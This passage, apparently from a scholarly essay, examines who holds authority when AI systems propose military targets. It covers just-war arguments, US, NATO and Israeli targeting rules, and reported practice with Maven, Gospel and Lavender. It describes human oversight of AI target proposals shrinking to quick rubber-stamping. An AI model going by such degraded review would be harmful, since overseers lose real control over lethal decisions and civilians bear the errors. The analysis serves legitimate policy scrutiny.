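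Phillips then asks, "Who went to war here?" The machines are not a state, so they could not go to war in their own right. The government did not choose this fight either, and he concludes that a war without the will of the state behind it is unjust. He also raises a practical worry that if no state began the fighting, it is unclear whether the law of armed conflict governs it, and the people under attack may lose its protection.

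A defender of the system can reply that the state authorized it in advance. The government did not foresee this particular conflict, but it gave the machines the job of protecting its interests, and international law already treats the acts of some bodies as the acts of the state that empowered them. Phillips answers, in part, that advocates of such weapons, notably MacIntosh (2016) in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, want machines to enforce the law impartially, so the machines' wars would serve justice and not a nation's political will. This answer works only against those advocates, because a government could install the same system purely to protect its own citizens.

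Phillips's stronger answer is that in the ideal case nobody could use Benbaji's vetoes, because the system acts before the public or the war's supposed beneficiaries hear of the threat. He concludes that such a system cannot represent the state in the right way.

The veto is missing partly because of how the system is designed. Engineers could include a means of recall, though MacIntosh (2021), in *Fire and Forget*, points out that the enemy could use a recall radio link to take over the weapon. The public could also use its veto earlier, by refusing to have the system at all. States also let people use force when they cannot be recalled. A government may give a border garrison standing orders to resist an invasion even if the garrison cannot contact the capital, and if the garrison opens fire, nobody doubts that it fights for the state.

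However, the garrison's orders cover an attack that is already happening, and its commander has to see that it is. Phillips's system strikes first, based on a prediction, against people no official has considered. Advance permission can make the state answerable for the attack, because the state chose to install the system, but it can't supply a judgment that this threat, from this group, was worth a war. His argument therefore doesn't show that automation and authority conflict in principle, but it does show that a general permission leaves out that judgment about the particular case.

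Phillips does not end by calling for a ban. He allows that the requirement of legitimate authority may be at fault, and that a war which meets every other condition should be fought by whoever can fight it well. This is close to Fabre's position. He also finds it hard to imagine that a competent machine, free of human influence, would have started the Iraq War.

### Impartial machines as enforcers of law

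MacIntosh would welcome that conclusion. He points out that legal work is already divided. Legislators make rules, judges apply them, police officers enforce them, and the people lower down carry out decisions from above almost automatically. Nobody has to master all of law or morality, so a machine would only need to do one job as well as a fallible person does. He adds that people are biased, tired and weak-willed, while a machine could apply the same principles to everybody. He concludes that commitment to the rule of law requires automating as much of it as possible.

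He imagines that we are tempted to arm one side in a civil war but fear it will use our weapons for revenge. Autonomous weapons we had programmed might win the war and spare the losers. He also imagines "WebGeneral", a program that would prompt platoon leaders for the risk to civilians and the importance of a target, then authorize or refuse the mission. He thinks this program would be easier to build than a robot soldier, because recognising objects is harder for computers than applying rules. The machine would hold engagement authority and a human would carry out its decision, the reverse of the arrangement governments describe.

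One objection, made by Schieman (2024) in *LAWS and the Law*, is that following the laws of war demands far more than people realise, partly because rules differ in kind, their words shift in meaning, and an agent may have to reason about a situation as a whole. MacIntosh anticipates part of this. He distinguishes between seeing law as clear rules to apply literally and seeing it as a continuing argument about ambiguous rules, and replies that even on the second view law is only ever "good enough". He also concedes that a machine that fully understood law would have to know when to break it.

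A perfectly accurate WebGeneral would still face the question that Stone and Mittelstadt raise. In the civil war example, the machines are impartial between the two sides, but "we" wrote the program, and the example gives no reason why we are entitled to settle another country's war. A foreign judge does not gain jurisdiction by being fairer than the local ones. As a safeguard, MacIntosh relies on programmers working at leisure while citizens, legislators and judges check their work. If the machine's rulings deserve respect partly because those people approved its program, then its authority comes from them.

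### Whether the decision to kill can be delegated

Opponents of autonomous weapons often hold that nobody may hand the decision to kill to a machine, however good the machine is. MacIntosh describes two versions of this view and rejects both. Mary Ellen O'Connell, a scholar of international law, argues that a human being must decide close to the moment of killing, because that is the last chance to reconsider. MacIntosh compares this to the final telephone call to a governor before an execution. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, argues that the law must respect public morality even where no treaty has codified it, and that the public expects meaningful human control over weapons. He also suspects that human dignity requires a person, not a machine, to bring about a death.

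MacIntosh's main reply is that control by morality matters more than control by humans. We would choose a good robot that would kill only the guilty over a bad man who would kill someone innocent. O'Connell's requirement also cannot hold without exception, because nobody can reconsider and stop a bullet that is about to hit. Reconsidering also sometimes makes a decision worse. An officer who has made a careful plan may know that confusion or fear will later tempt her to abandon it.

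MacIntosh answers the appeal to dignity with examples. Villagers about to be overrun by murderous attackers would surely switch on an automatic sentry gun. A prisoner facing a slow beheading might prefer a quick death from a machine, and might find it easier to bear than a human killer's contempt. A man dying of thirst would drink water dropped by a drone. These examples show that death by machine isn't always the worst option. They are weaker evidence that it wrongs nobody, and MacIntosh allows that an inherent wrong may still be the lesser evil.

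Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, also defend the use of killer robots, but without adding up harms and benefits across people, and they deny that responsibility is the crucial moral question. *The Moral Case for the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) bases its argument on what armies owe their own soldiers. It argues that in an otherwise just war, weapons that reliably follow the law would spare soldiers moral and psychological risk.

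MacIntosh replies that armies already delegate killing. A commander sends out a subordinate who uses his own criteria for when to fire, and the commander often cannot say beforehand who will die. If that is acceptable, MacIntosh sees no reason why the subordinate has to be human.

Aquinas wrote of a person using the sword "as commissioned by another". A commission goes to someone who can understand its limits, refuse an unlawful order and stand trial for exceeding it. A present-day targeting program can do none of these things, any more than a sword can. An officer who switches one on has therefore not commissioned it, and any authority to kill stays with her. This claim is narrower than O'Connell's or Asaro's. It holds that using an autonomous weapon is always somebody's act, but it does not forbid such weapons. It would have to change if a machine could one day accept a commission and answer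 for it.

### When the machine only proposes

Much of Phillips's case no longer applies when a person approves each strike, because somebody then knows about the attack before it happens and can stop it. Phillips himself says that with armed drones, computers may help with targeting, but a human chain of command still decides whom to attack and when. He holds that analysis is not decision-making.

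The point about time and knowledge still holds. In the ideal case, the system notified the armed forces, but the notice was worthless because they could not act on it. An approver who can reject a target but has no time to do so, or no information that could lead her to, is in much the same position. She contributes only what the government did when it installed the autonomous system, which is a general willingness for attacks of this sort to happen.

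MacIntosh, who is on the other side of the debate, also discusses such people. He remarks that in some current systems the human role is so algorithmic that the person has no real power to decide, yet she still carries the guilt. He proposes to spare her conscience by letting the machine do her job. But on his description, the person who wrote her instructions was making the decision all along, so removing her would not leave a gap in the chain of authority.

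Her veto also differs from Benbaji's because it is part of her job and her superiors can take it away. Neither her approval nor her rejection of a proposal shows whether the people she serves want the campaign.

Phillips's original question still applies fully in one kind of case. He is writing about conflicts with armed groups, in which states increasingly attack named individuals, sometimes far from any battlefield. Suppose the software proposes a man who belongs to a group the state has never fought, in a country where the state has no forces. If the major approves, she may be starting an armed conflict. Her power to order attacks within an existing war does not cover that, however carefully she examines the man's file. Because this strike is a resort to war, she cannot rely on the usual reply that authority concerns only the resort to war.

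### Advice on whether to go to war

Governments may also use AI for advice on whether to go to war. In *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, Renic (2026) examines two tests that seem to suit AI because they involve estimating probabilities: whether a war has a reasonable prospect of success, and whether a limited strike will escalate. He leaves aside the criterion of legitimate authority, but his argument bears on it.

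Renic concedes that human leaders have a dismal record. They overestimate their chances, and they fight out of revenge, fear and frustration, none of which affects a program. But he objects that success has no common scale. For Ukraine it could mean retaking Crimea, recovering everything that Russia has seized since 2022, or surviving as an independent state. Before the NATO intervention in Libya in 2011, a good enough system would have correctly predicted a swift military victory, but the country fell apart politically afterward.

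A program can therefore estimate the chance of success only after somebody has decided what counts as success. In Aquinas's terms, that decision belongs to whoever is responsible for the common good. A ruler who accepts the program's definition of success along with its percentage has given up that decision, perhaps without realising it. Renic wants governments to keep some deliberate inefficiency in the process so that people have room to weigh legal and moral considerations. He also wants governments to test these systems to find the points at which human control stops being real. By control he means the inclination to reason morally as well as the ability to intervene.

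Lóránt (2025), in *Mesterséges intelligencia és legitim autoritás a modern hadviselésben* ("Artificial intelligence and legitimate authority in modern warfare"), argues that AI weakens the traditional understanding of legitimate authority but does not invalidate the principle. He applies the principle to conduct in war as well as to the decision to fight. Following the political philosopher Michael Walzer, he treats authority as a moral role that carries responsibility, not just a legal position. In his view, AI systems can serve as tools of a legitimate authority but cannot be the source or holder of that authority, because they have no moral sense.

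Lóránt sees three problems. Commanders often cannot follow the reasoning behind a proposal, private companies enter the chain of responsibility, and human supervision can become a formality. His evidence comes from the war in Ukraine, mostly through press reports. One Ukrainian company's software lets a single technician direct up to seven drones at once. The chief executive of the American software firm Palantir has claimed that its systems are responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine, though he has a commercial interest in saying so. These examples show that armies rely heavily on such tools, but not how well any particular officer judged a target.

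Lóránt also attributes to the historian James Turner Johnson the claim that AI systems are becoming strategic actors in practice, but the article he cites is by a different scholar, James Johnson. The citation therefore does not show that the historian of the just war tradition has extended the principle to machines.

Part of the remedy Lóránt favours comes from Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter, who think it practically impossible for people to intervene meaningfully in the stress of combat. They want governments to settle the main questions about proportionality and about telling fighters from civilians in peacetime, when experts can advise and the public can debate. This is again advance authorization, but with better preparation than in Phillips's case. Such rules could have more democratic backing than an order from an exhausted officer. Although they could set how many civilian deaths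 a given kind of target might justify, they could not establish whether the man loading pipes onto a truck was a fighter.

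## Who is assigned the power to approve a strike?

An army has to settle in advance which officer may judge whether the man loading pipes is a fighter. In the United States, the power to order attacks passes from the president to the secretary of defense, then to the general or admiral in charge of a region, and through that commander's subordinates to the officer with engagement authority. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, covers AI in national security and defines the chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals" through which authority passes. Because the definition covers only individuals, a program cannot be part of the chain.

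### What each level keeps for itself

The head of government decides whether to fight, against whom and in which countries, and usually reserves decisions that could widen the war. The defence minister approves the rules of engagement, the standing orders on when and whom forces may attack. The theatre commander, who runs the campaign in a region, turns the government's aims into priorities, approves lists of targets and delegates the power to approve strikes to subordinates, within limits. For example, an officer might be allowed to approve strikes on rocket crews in one district for a month. The officer can refuse a strike but can't widen these limits. Governments publish little about the limits, which change from one operation to the next.

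A more senior official often makes the decision when a strike is expected to harm civilians. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American air commanders needed approval from Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defense, for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. Michael Gordon of the *New York Times* reported that they proposed more than 50 such strikes and that Rumsfeld approved them all. This could be because his staff sent him only the strongest cases or because his review added little.

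Military planners call such a number a non-combatant casualty cut-off value. The number determines who decides on a strike. Whether the strike is lawful depends partly on what it would gain, so a strike below the number is still unlawful if it would gain almost nothing, and one above it may be lawful if it would gain a great deal.

Suppose the major may approve strikes with up to five expected civilian deaths, and a strike on the farmhouse would kill any of its twelve neighbours who are at home. If software estimates that each neighbour has a 40% chance of being at home, the expected toll is 4.8 and the major decides. If the estimate is 45%, the toll is 5.4 and the decision goes to a general. The people who built the software have therefore influenced who decides on this strike, probably without realising it.

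The limit also applies to each strike separately. A hundred strikes with four expected civilian deaths each would kill about 400 civilians, and the general would not review any of the strikes. Software that proposes targets quickly makes this more likely, though a commander could add a limit on total expected deaths.

*Testing the Limits* (2026), published on the international law blog Opinio Juris, objects that numerical thresholds replace context-dependent assessments and so narrow a commander's discretion. Dorsey (2025), in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting*, likewise argues that relying too heavily on computation can displace the qualitative judgement that proportionality requires, and may make civilian harm seem normal. This is a serious problem if officers treat a threshold as an allowance they may use up. A threshold is easier to defend as a trigger for review, because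 without one each officer would decide which cases were grave enough to refer to a superior.

### Leaders who chose the targets

Some leaders have kept decisions about individual strikes for themselves. During the bombing of North Vietnam from 1965 to 1968, President Lyndon Johnson reviewed proposed targets at Tuesday lunches with his secretaries of state and defense and a few advisers. They weighed each target's military value against the risk to aircrews, the likely civilian deaths and the danger of bringing China or the Soviet Union into the war. Admiral Ulysses S. Grant Sharp, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, later complained that the group also decided the number of sorties and sometimes the tactics, and that no professional military officer attended the lunches until late 1967.

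Johnson had good reason to keep some of these decisions, since a bomb that fell near the Chinese border might have started another war, and only he could answer for that. That reason doesn't apply to tactics. Johnson's commanders knew more about flying and air defences than he did, so by Raz's test they had the better claim to authority there.

President Barack Obama took a similar role in the American drone programme. Jo Becker and Scott Shane reported in the *New York Times* in 2012 that he approved every strike in Yemen and Somalia, and the riskier ones in Pakistan, which were about a third of the total there. Officials from across the government met by video link to discuss suspects and recommend names to him. In 2013 he issued written guidance for strikes outside areas of active hostilities. Under that guidance, senior officials reviewed each nomination and sent it to the president if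 they disagreed or if the suspect was an American. Donald Trump dropped that review in 2017, and in 2022 Joe Biden again required the president's approval before officials could add a name to the target list.

These presidents were also approving proposals that other people had prepared. In December 2009 Obama approved a cruise missile strike on a suspected training camp at al-Majalah in Yemen. A Yemeni parliamentary inquiry later counted 41 dead civilians, most of them women and children. No American official had more authority to order the strike, but that authority did not improve the information about who was in the camp. American officials also carried out "signature strikes" on men whose names they did not know, because the men's behaviour fitted a pattern. Whoever approved such strikes in advance was approving the pattern, much like a commander who tells analysts to accept every target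 above a certain score.

In August 2015 a British drone killed Reyaad Khan, a British member of Islamic State, in Syria. Prime Minister David Cameron told Parliament that the defence secretary had authorised the strike after senior ministers agreed they should be ready to act and the attorney general advised that there was a legal basis. Parliament had approved air strikes in Iraq but not yet in Syria. Authorising the strike was therefore close to entering a new conflict, and the argument about Phillips's case implies that ministers should make that kind of decision, not the officer controlling the drone.

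A president who spent ten minutes on each of the 136 entries in the invented phone list would need almost 23 hours. Leaders can decide on individual strikes only if there are few candidates, or if other people have already discarded most of them.

### The targeting cycle

In larger campaigns, American forces use a six-phase procedure called the joint targeting cycle, which the different services share. The latest public edition of the American doctrine is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018). NATO's cycle has the same six phases under slightly different names. In practice the phases overlap, and a target may go back for more work. Intelligence staff supply and check the evidence, and lawyers advise throughout but normally don't approve strikes. A commander or the commander's delegate decides whether to strike.

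**Phase 1: end state and commander's objectives.** The commander decides what the operation should achieve within the government's aims, such as ending rocket fire on a town. Intelligence staff describe the enemy, and lawyers explain the mandate and the rules of engagement. Software might predict which losses would weaken the enemy most. It doesn't propose targets yet, but the choice of objective affects what it proposes later. If the commander decides to go after rocket crews instead of launchers, analysts will set the software to look for people.

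Most machine proposals for planned strikes enter in **phase 2, target development and prioritization**. Analysts study the enemy's organisation, pick out particular people or places and build a file on each. During vetting, intelligence staff check whether the evidence supports the file. During validation, targeting staff and lawyers check whether the target serves the commander's objectives and whether the law and the rules of engagement allow an attack. They also consult a no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals. A coordination board then reviews and ranks the nominated targets for the commander.

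Vetting should remove the pump repairer's name from the list. But if the analyst has only the phone records, the name will probably stay on, and the file will reach the board with a human endorsement.

In phase 3, capabilities analysis, specialists match weapons to targets and estimate the damage, including harm to civilians. Lawyers ask whether another weapon or time of day would do less harm. Software can propose the weapon and calculate the expected number of deaths, and that number may determine how senior the approver must be.

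In phase 4, called "commander's decision and force assignment", the commander or a deputy with delegated power approves the ranked list of targets and assigns aircraft, artillery or other forces. Software can suggest the ranking or which aircraft should attack which target. Approving the list doesn't necessarily mean ordering a strike on each target, because hours or days may pass before a strike and the facts may change.

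In phase 5, mission planning and force execution, the unit plans the attack, intelligence staff look for changes, and the officer with engagement authority gives or withholds the order. Many targets appear too late for the plan, so staff use "dynamic targeting", which fits the work into a short sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. A machine proposal can enter at this point, for example as a box around a truck on live video. One officer may then have to confirm the target's identity, judge the civilian harm and approve the attack within minutes, with a lawyer present if time allows.

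NATO allies differ on when a target's identity must be checked. In a reservation to *AJP-3.9* (2016), the alliance's targeting doctrine, Italy held that dynamic targets are the only ones staff must always positively identify in this phase. An officer ordering a planned strike might therefore assume that somebody identified the target earlier, while the people who built the target's file assume that the officer will check again.

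In phase 6, assessment, analysts judge what the strike achieved, and the commander decides whether to attack again. Software can compare images from before and after the strike and propose another. If an analyst records the pump repairer as a dead member of a rocket crew, the mistake may count as evidence against the people he used to phone.

Several people in the cycle can catch an error, but only if they have time and independent evidence. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* warns that armies that use AI to speed up the cycle's phases risk relying too heavily on unverified outputs.

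### The legal duties of the people who plan and decide

National rules determine who may order an attack, while international law places duties on whoever does so. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and to choose means and methods that avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it. They must also refrain from any attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage.

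Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires an attacker to call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. It also requires effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol, but both accept that customary law requires precautions.

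The captain who knowingly approves a strike without engagement authority has still decided upon an attack, so the duties apply to her as well as to the major. An analyst who builds the target file may count as someone who plans it. States have disagreed about how far down the chain of command the duties apply. Switzerland ratified the Protocol with a reservation that limited them to commanders of battalions and larger units, and withdrew it in 2005. Britain declared that the duty to cancel an attack applies only to people with the authority and the practical possibility to do so. An engineer who set the software's threshold months earlier is a harder case, because he did not plan any particular attack.

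"Feasible" roughly means practicable in the circumstances, including military ones. If the major could have called up the man's other visits in a minute, her failure to ask for them is hard to defend. An army that allows her only twenty seconds might reply that nothing more was feasible, but Human Rights Watch argues in *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) that a party that deliberately shortens the time for verification cannot use the lack of time as an excuse. This seems right for a planned strike, but less clearly so when a crew is about to launch a rocket, because then the enemy has set the deadline.

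Lawyers judge such decisions by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time. In the *Galić* case (2003), the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances, making reasonable use of that information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* calls the standard relatively subjective and says it leaves commanders significant room for judgment.

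*AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, by Dorsey and Bo, disputes the common view that these systems merely aid human decision-makers and therefore need less regulation than autonomous weapons. Armies use them for assessments that Article 57 requires, including those of precautions and proportionality. The farmhouse case shows how this can strain the duty to verify, because the high score looks like a completed check when the score itself needs checking. The reasonable-commander standard also becomes harder to apply, because the "information available" now includes large amounts of data that no officer has seen and that only software could search.

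An approver can go wrong by relying on the software too much or too little. The Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed* asks whether an officer who fails to understand or use a tool that the army provides has still assessed the available information in good faith. It notes that the law doesn't require commanders to use any specific technology or accept every recommendation.

How much weight the major gives the software's output should depend on what it has found. If she ignores a warning that six children are in the building, she has disregarded information that might have made the strike unlawful. If she declines to attack a man it labels a fighter, she has broken no rule on precautions, though her superiors may complain. Article 57 requires reasons for attacking, so a warning about civilians should influence her more than a proposal to kill.

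### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The best-known American rule on human judgment is Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The current public version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its central requirement is that designers build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that the people in charge of them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force.

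This is mainly a rule about how weapons are designed, and a weapon can allow judgment that a particular officer never exercises. The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each target. A commander who releases an autonomous weapon in a limited area for a limited time might comply by judging the situation beforehand. Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the 2023 version, told Breaking Defense that it does not prohibit any particular weapon system. Other provisions require anyone who authorises, directs or operates these weapons to use appropriate care and follow the law of war. The armed services must also certify that operators have been trained to exercise judgment.

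The directive expressly excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon covers weapons that point out potential targets to an operator, as long as the operator still chooses among them. A drone whose own software marks the farmhouse for its operator would meet that definition. Software at a headquarters that only lists suspicious phones, for people who will later choose an aircraft, probably would not. This is uncertain because the directive takes its definition of "weapon system" from the department's dictionary, which includes equipment related to a weapon.

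Even if the directive did cover the headquarters software, its strictest procedure probably would not apply. That procedure requires three senior officials, including the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary may waive this review in urgent cases. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are some defensive systems that an operator supervises. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the software that selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system.

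The definitions also limit what an operator can approve. She may select an individual target or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a general class, such as a model of tank. "Every phone that scores above 0.9" looks like a general class. If the army tells an operator to approve everything above that score, and she does so without considering the entries, it is doubtful that she has selected anyone. If she has not, a weapon that then attacks those phones does not meet the definition of semi-autonomous, even if it is labelled that way.

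Decision-support software outside the directive still comes under the department's six tenets for responsible AI, but these are weaker because they are set out in a memo, not a binding instruction. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, on 10 of the department's more than 300 AI weapons and projects. Most project teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. However, four of the ten officials surveyed said their project's requirements did not align with them, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The sample is small and some projects were at an early stage, so these figures cannot show how often the department ignores its guidance.

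### Revisions in 2026

Trump's June memorandum ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and a review every year after that. The update is supposed to help the armed forces adopt AI systems that respect the chain of command. A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the secretary of defense about the risks of a hasty revision and asked what safeguards there would be if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours tighter definitions within the existing framework. No revised directive appears to have become public by late 2026, though an unpublished one may exist.

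In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revision of its targeting doctrine but did not publish it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries a report by Bloomberg journalists who saw the revision. According to them, it says that humans currently initiate actions, and describes future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also keeps commanders responsible for priorities, effects and timing, and warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

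If "actions" includes attacks, such a change would shift the power to approve even if the same major stayed in the role. At present, no strike happens if she is busy with another case and doesn't respond, whereas under monitoring the strike would go ahead unless she stopped it. The phrase might instead refer to less serious steps, such as moving a camera or starting a search, and it is unclear from the published extracts which is meant.

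### British, NATO and Israeli rules

British policy covers military AI in general, including software that is not part of a weapon. The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional discussion, reports that JSP 936, a November 2024 Ministry of Defence publication, uses the standard of "appropriate human oversight". The ministry's wider policy refers to meaningful human control through human involvement suited to the context. This wording applies more readily to a headquarters target list than the American Directive 3000.09 does, but neither specifies how closely an approver must examine each entry.

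NATO's principles for military AI call for appropriate levels of judgment and care, and for clear human responsibility. The alliance also has to combine the authority of many governments. The North Atlantic Council, on which all members sit, can place sites on the no-strike list. A German reservation to the 2016 doctrine notes that the council may list a site for policy reasons, so attacking a listed site is not always illegal. States that contribute forces to a coalition often appoint a "red card holder", an officer who can keep their aircraft out of a strike that national law or policy forbids. The veto applies to a single strike, and the coalition may still be able to send another member's aircraft.

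The allies don't fully agree on what a target is, either. A reservation to the later edition of NATO's *AJP-3.9* records that the United States defines a target as something that performs a function for the threat. NATO's definition includes people whose attitudes or behaviour the alliance wants to influence, by non-lethal as well as lethal means. A program built to NATO's wider definition could therefore list people whom the American definition excludes, so an officer who receives the list needs to know which definition the program uses.

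Israel's detailed procedures are not public. JUSTICE, a journal of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, describes them as limiting AI to gathering intelligence early in a target's "life cycle", before other staff corroborate the information and legal advisers review the proposed attack. Outsiders cannot tell how much corroboration an analyst must find before a name moves to the next stage, and journalists and the army have disagreed about what happened in Gaza. In 2006 Israel's Supreme Court ruled that the targeted killing of civilians who take a direct part in hostilities requires well-based information about each person and an independent investigation after each attack. A score showing only that a man's calls resembled those of fighters would hardly meet the first requirement without further evidence.

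## What happens between a machine's proposal and a human's approval?

Written procedures describe several checks that a machine's proposal must pass, but armies rarely publish how long the checks take or how often reviewers reject a proposal. Outsiders learn what happens in practice mostly from journalists with inside sources, demonstrations that officials choose to give, and occasional remarks by generals. Nadibaidze and colleagues warn that without privileged access, it is hard to identify the precise role of such software in a particular use of force. The public record is fullest for the American Maven Smart System and two Israeli programs, Lavender and Gospel.

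### The Maven Smart System

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in April 2017 to apply AI to targeting and logistics, starting with software that recognises objects in drone video. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Hendrix (2026) interviewed Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a history of the project. She says that Drew Cukor, the Marine intelligence officer who ran it day to day, wanted to bypass the intelligence branch and deliver AI directly to operations staff. The resulting platform, which the software firm Palantir builds, is therefore a tool for the people who run attacks. Intelligence staff normally vet targets, so it matters whether detections still go through them first.

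Every American combatant command now uses the system. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, notes that the Pentagon made it a "program of record" in March 2026, a status meant to secure its funding.

Public descriptions give a rough picture of how a proposal moves through the platform. The platform first takes in data from satellites, drones, radars, written intelligence reports and other sources. Manson counts more than 179 feeds, according to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). Computer vision software marks objects in the imagery, such as a truck or a launcher. Language models, including Anthropic's Claude, handle text. The Pentagon has not published exactly what these models do, but summarising reports and matching them to places on the map are obvious uses.

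A detection then enters a queue. Lyngaas's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* describes a Palantir video in which Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated this step. The software identified potential targets and moved them into a "workflow" for military leaders to consider. Stanley said staff had previously used eight or nine separate systems and moved detections between them by hand.

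The published accounts of the demonstration do not cover the remaining steps. If those steps follow the targeting cycle, someone reviews the detection, targeting staff nominate it as a target, and an officer with engagement authority orders or refuses the strike. Several people may approve the same target at different stages, so "a human approved the target" could refer to any of them.

Nothing public shows how much of the supporting evidence a reviewer must open before passing an entry on. Detections used to be copied by hand, which was slow but made somebody look at each one again. Nobody appears to have measured how many errors that extra look caught, so the loss from dropping it may be small.

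### What the figures for Maven count

Manson's best-known figures are that the system could process around 1,000 targets a day before the Pentagon added language models, and 5,000 with them. "Process" here loosely means that the platform can handle that many potential targets. The figures do not count strikes or approvals, and they don't show how many of the entries were correct. It is also unclear whether a launcher that two sensors detect on two different days counts once or twice.

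Lyngaas reports a separate figure from Michael Kurilla, the retired general who commanded American forces in the Middle East during the 2025 bombing of Iran. Kurilla said his command had built a system that let it "dynamically prosecute" more than 1,000 targets every 24 hours. In American military usage, prosecuting a target normally means attacking it, so his figure is closer to a count of strikes.

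The 2026 war against Iran shows that a military may strike far fewer targets than its systems can process. Manson told Hendrix in early April that Central Command, the headquarters for the region, claimed to have hit more than 12,000 targets since the war began on 28 February. That is roughly 300 a day, compared with a reported capacity of 5,000 a day. The comparison is crude, because planners had chosen many of the targets before the war and the pace was uneven, with about 1,000 hit on the first day. Still, it shows that the 5,000 figure is not a number of attacks. If the platform ever ran at full capacity, people or other limits removed most of the targets it could have offered.

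Manson also describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first but came to trust it. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared on his screen, with little insight into why the software had flagged them. In a 2024 Bloomberg article, she reported that a targeter could sign off on up to 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it.

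The anecdote is about one man, and it is unclear from the published summary whether he was confirming detections or approving attacks. If he was confirming that a shape was a tank, other people still had to decide whether to strike it, so a quick click may have been reasonable. But a colleague later in the sequence could mistake his click for evidence that someone had examined the case.

The software's accuracy affects how much this matters. Soldiers told Manson for the 2024 article that human analysts identified tanks correctly about 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. At those rates, an analyst who accepted everything Maven proposed would have been less accurate than one working alone. Newer models may do better.

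### Gaza: Gospel and Lavender

The Israeli army's Gospel system proposes buildings and other structures as targets. In November 2023, the army described it on its website as a tool that gives recommendations to an analyst, with the aim of a complete match between the machine's recommendation and the person's identification. That aim is ambiguous, because a complete match could result from a very accurate machine or from analysts who never disagree with it.

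Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli army, said in a 2023 interview that the army used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that in the 2021 war the machine produced 100 a day. Yuval Abraham, a journalist for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported in November 2023, citing a former intelligence officer, that a person looked over Gospel's targets before each attack but did not need to spend much time on them. The army said it struck some 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war that began in October 2023, but did not say how many Gospel had proposed.

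Lavender proposed people as targets, according to a second report that Abraham published in April 2024. His sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and spoke anonymously. They said the program learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then scored almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to a military wing. Being in a chat group with a known militant could raise the score, as could frequently changing phones or addresses. At its peak early in the war, the list held as many as 37,000 people. The number changed when officers moved the threshold score for inclusion.

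About two weeks into the war, the officers said, staff checked several hundred of the names by hand and found that 90% belonged to the groups. The army then allowed much wider use of the list. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each suspected junior member, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The armed wings have no women, so a woman's voice on the phone revealed a mistake. The officers said nobody required them to find out why the program had chosen a name or to look at the underlying intelligence. They took more care over senior commanders.

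Another program, Where's Daddy?, then alerted staff when a listed man entered his family home. The officers said the army usually attacked junior members there, often at night and with unguided bombs, and accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each one. Sometimes the strike came hours after the alert, and the man had already left. Abraham's report doesn't name the people who gave the final orders. The *New York Times* reported in December 2024 that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that risked up to 20 civilian lives.

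The 10% error rate is the share of checked names that did not belong to the groups, in the judgment of the staff who checked them. It isn't the share of the dead who were civilians, which also depends on who else was in the house. The rate may not have held later, because lowering the threshold adds weaker cases to a list and probably raises the error rate. The officers said typical mistakes included relatives of militants, police and civil defence workers with similar patterns of communication, and people who had been given a militant's old phone.

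Most of those mistakes involve men. A check that the person is male would catch a phone that a fighter had passed on to his sister, but it would miss a policeman, a namesake or a brother. If the officers' account is right, the human reviewer checked only that the target was male and relied on the program to classify him as a fighter. The officer in the farmhouse case at least had the video and the record of visits in front of her.

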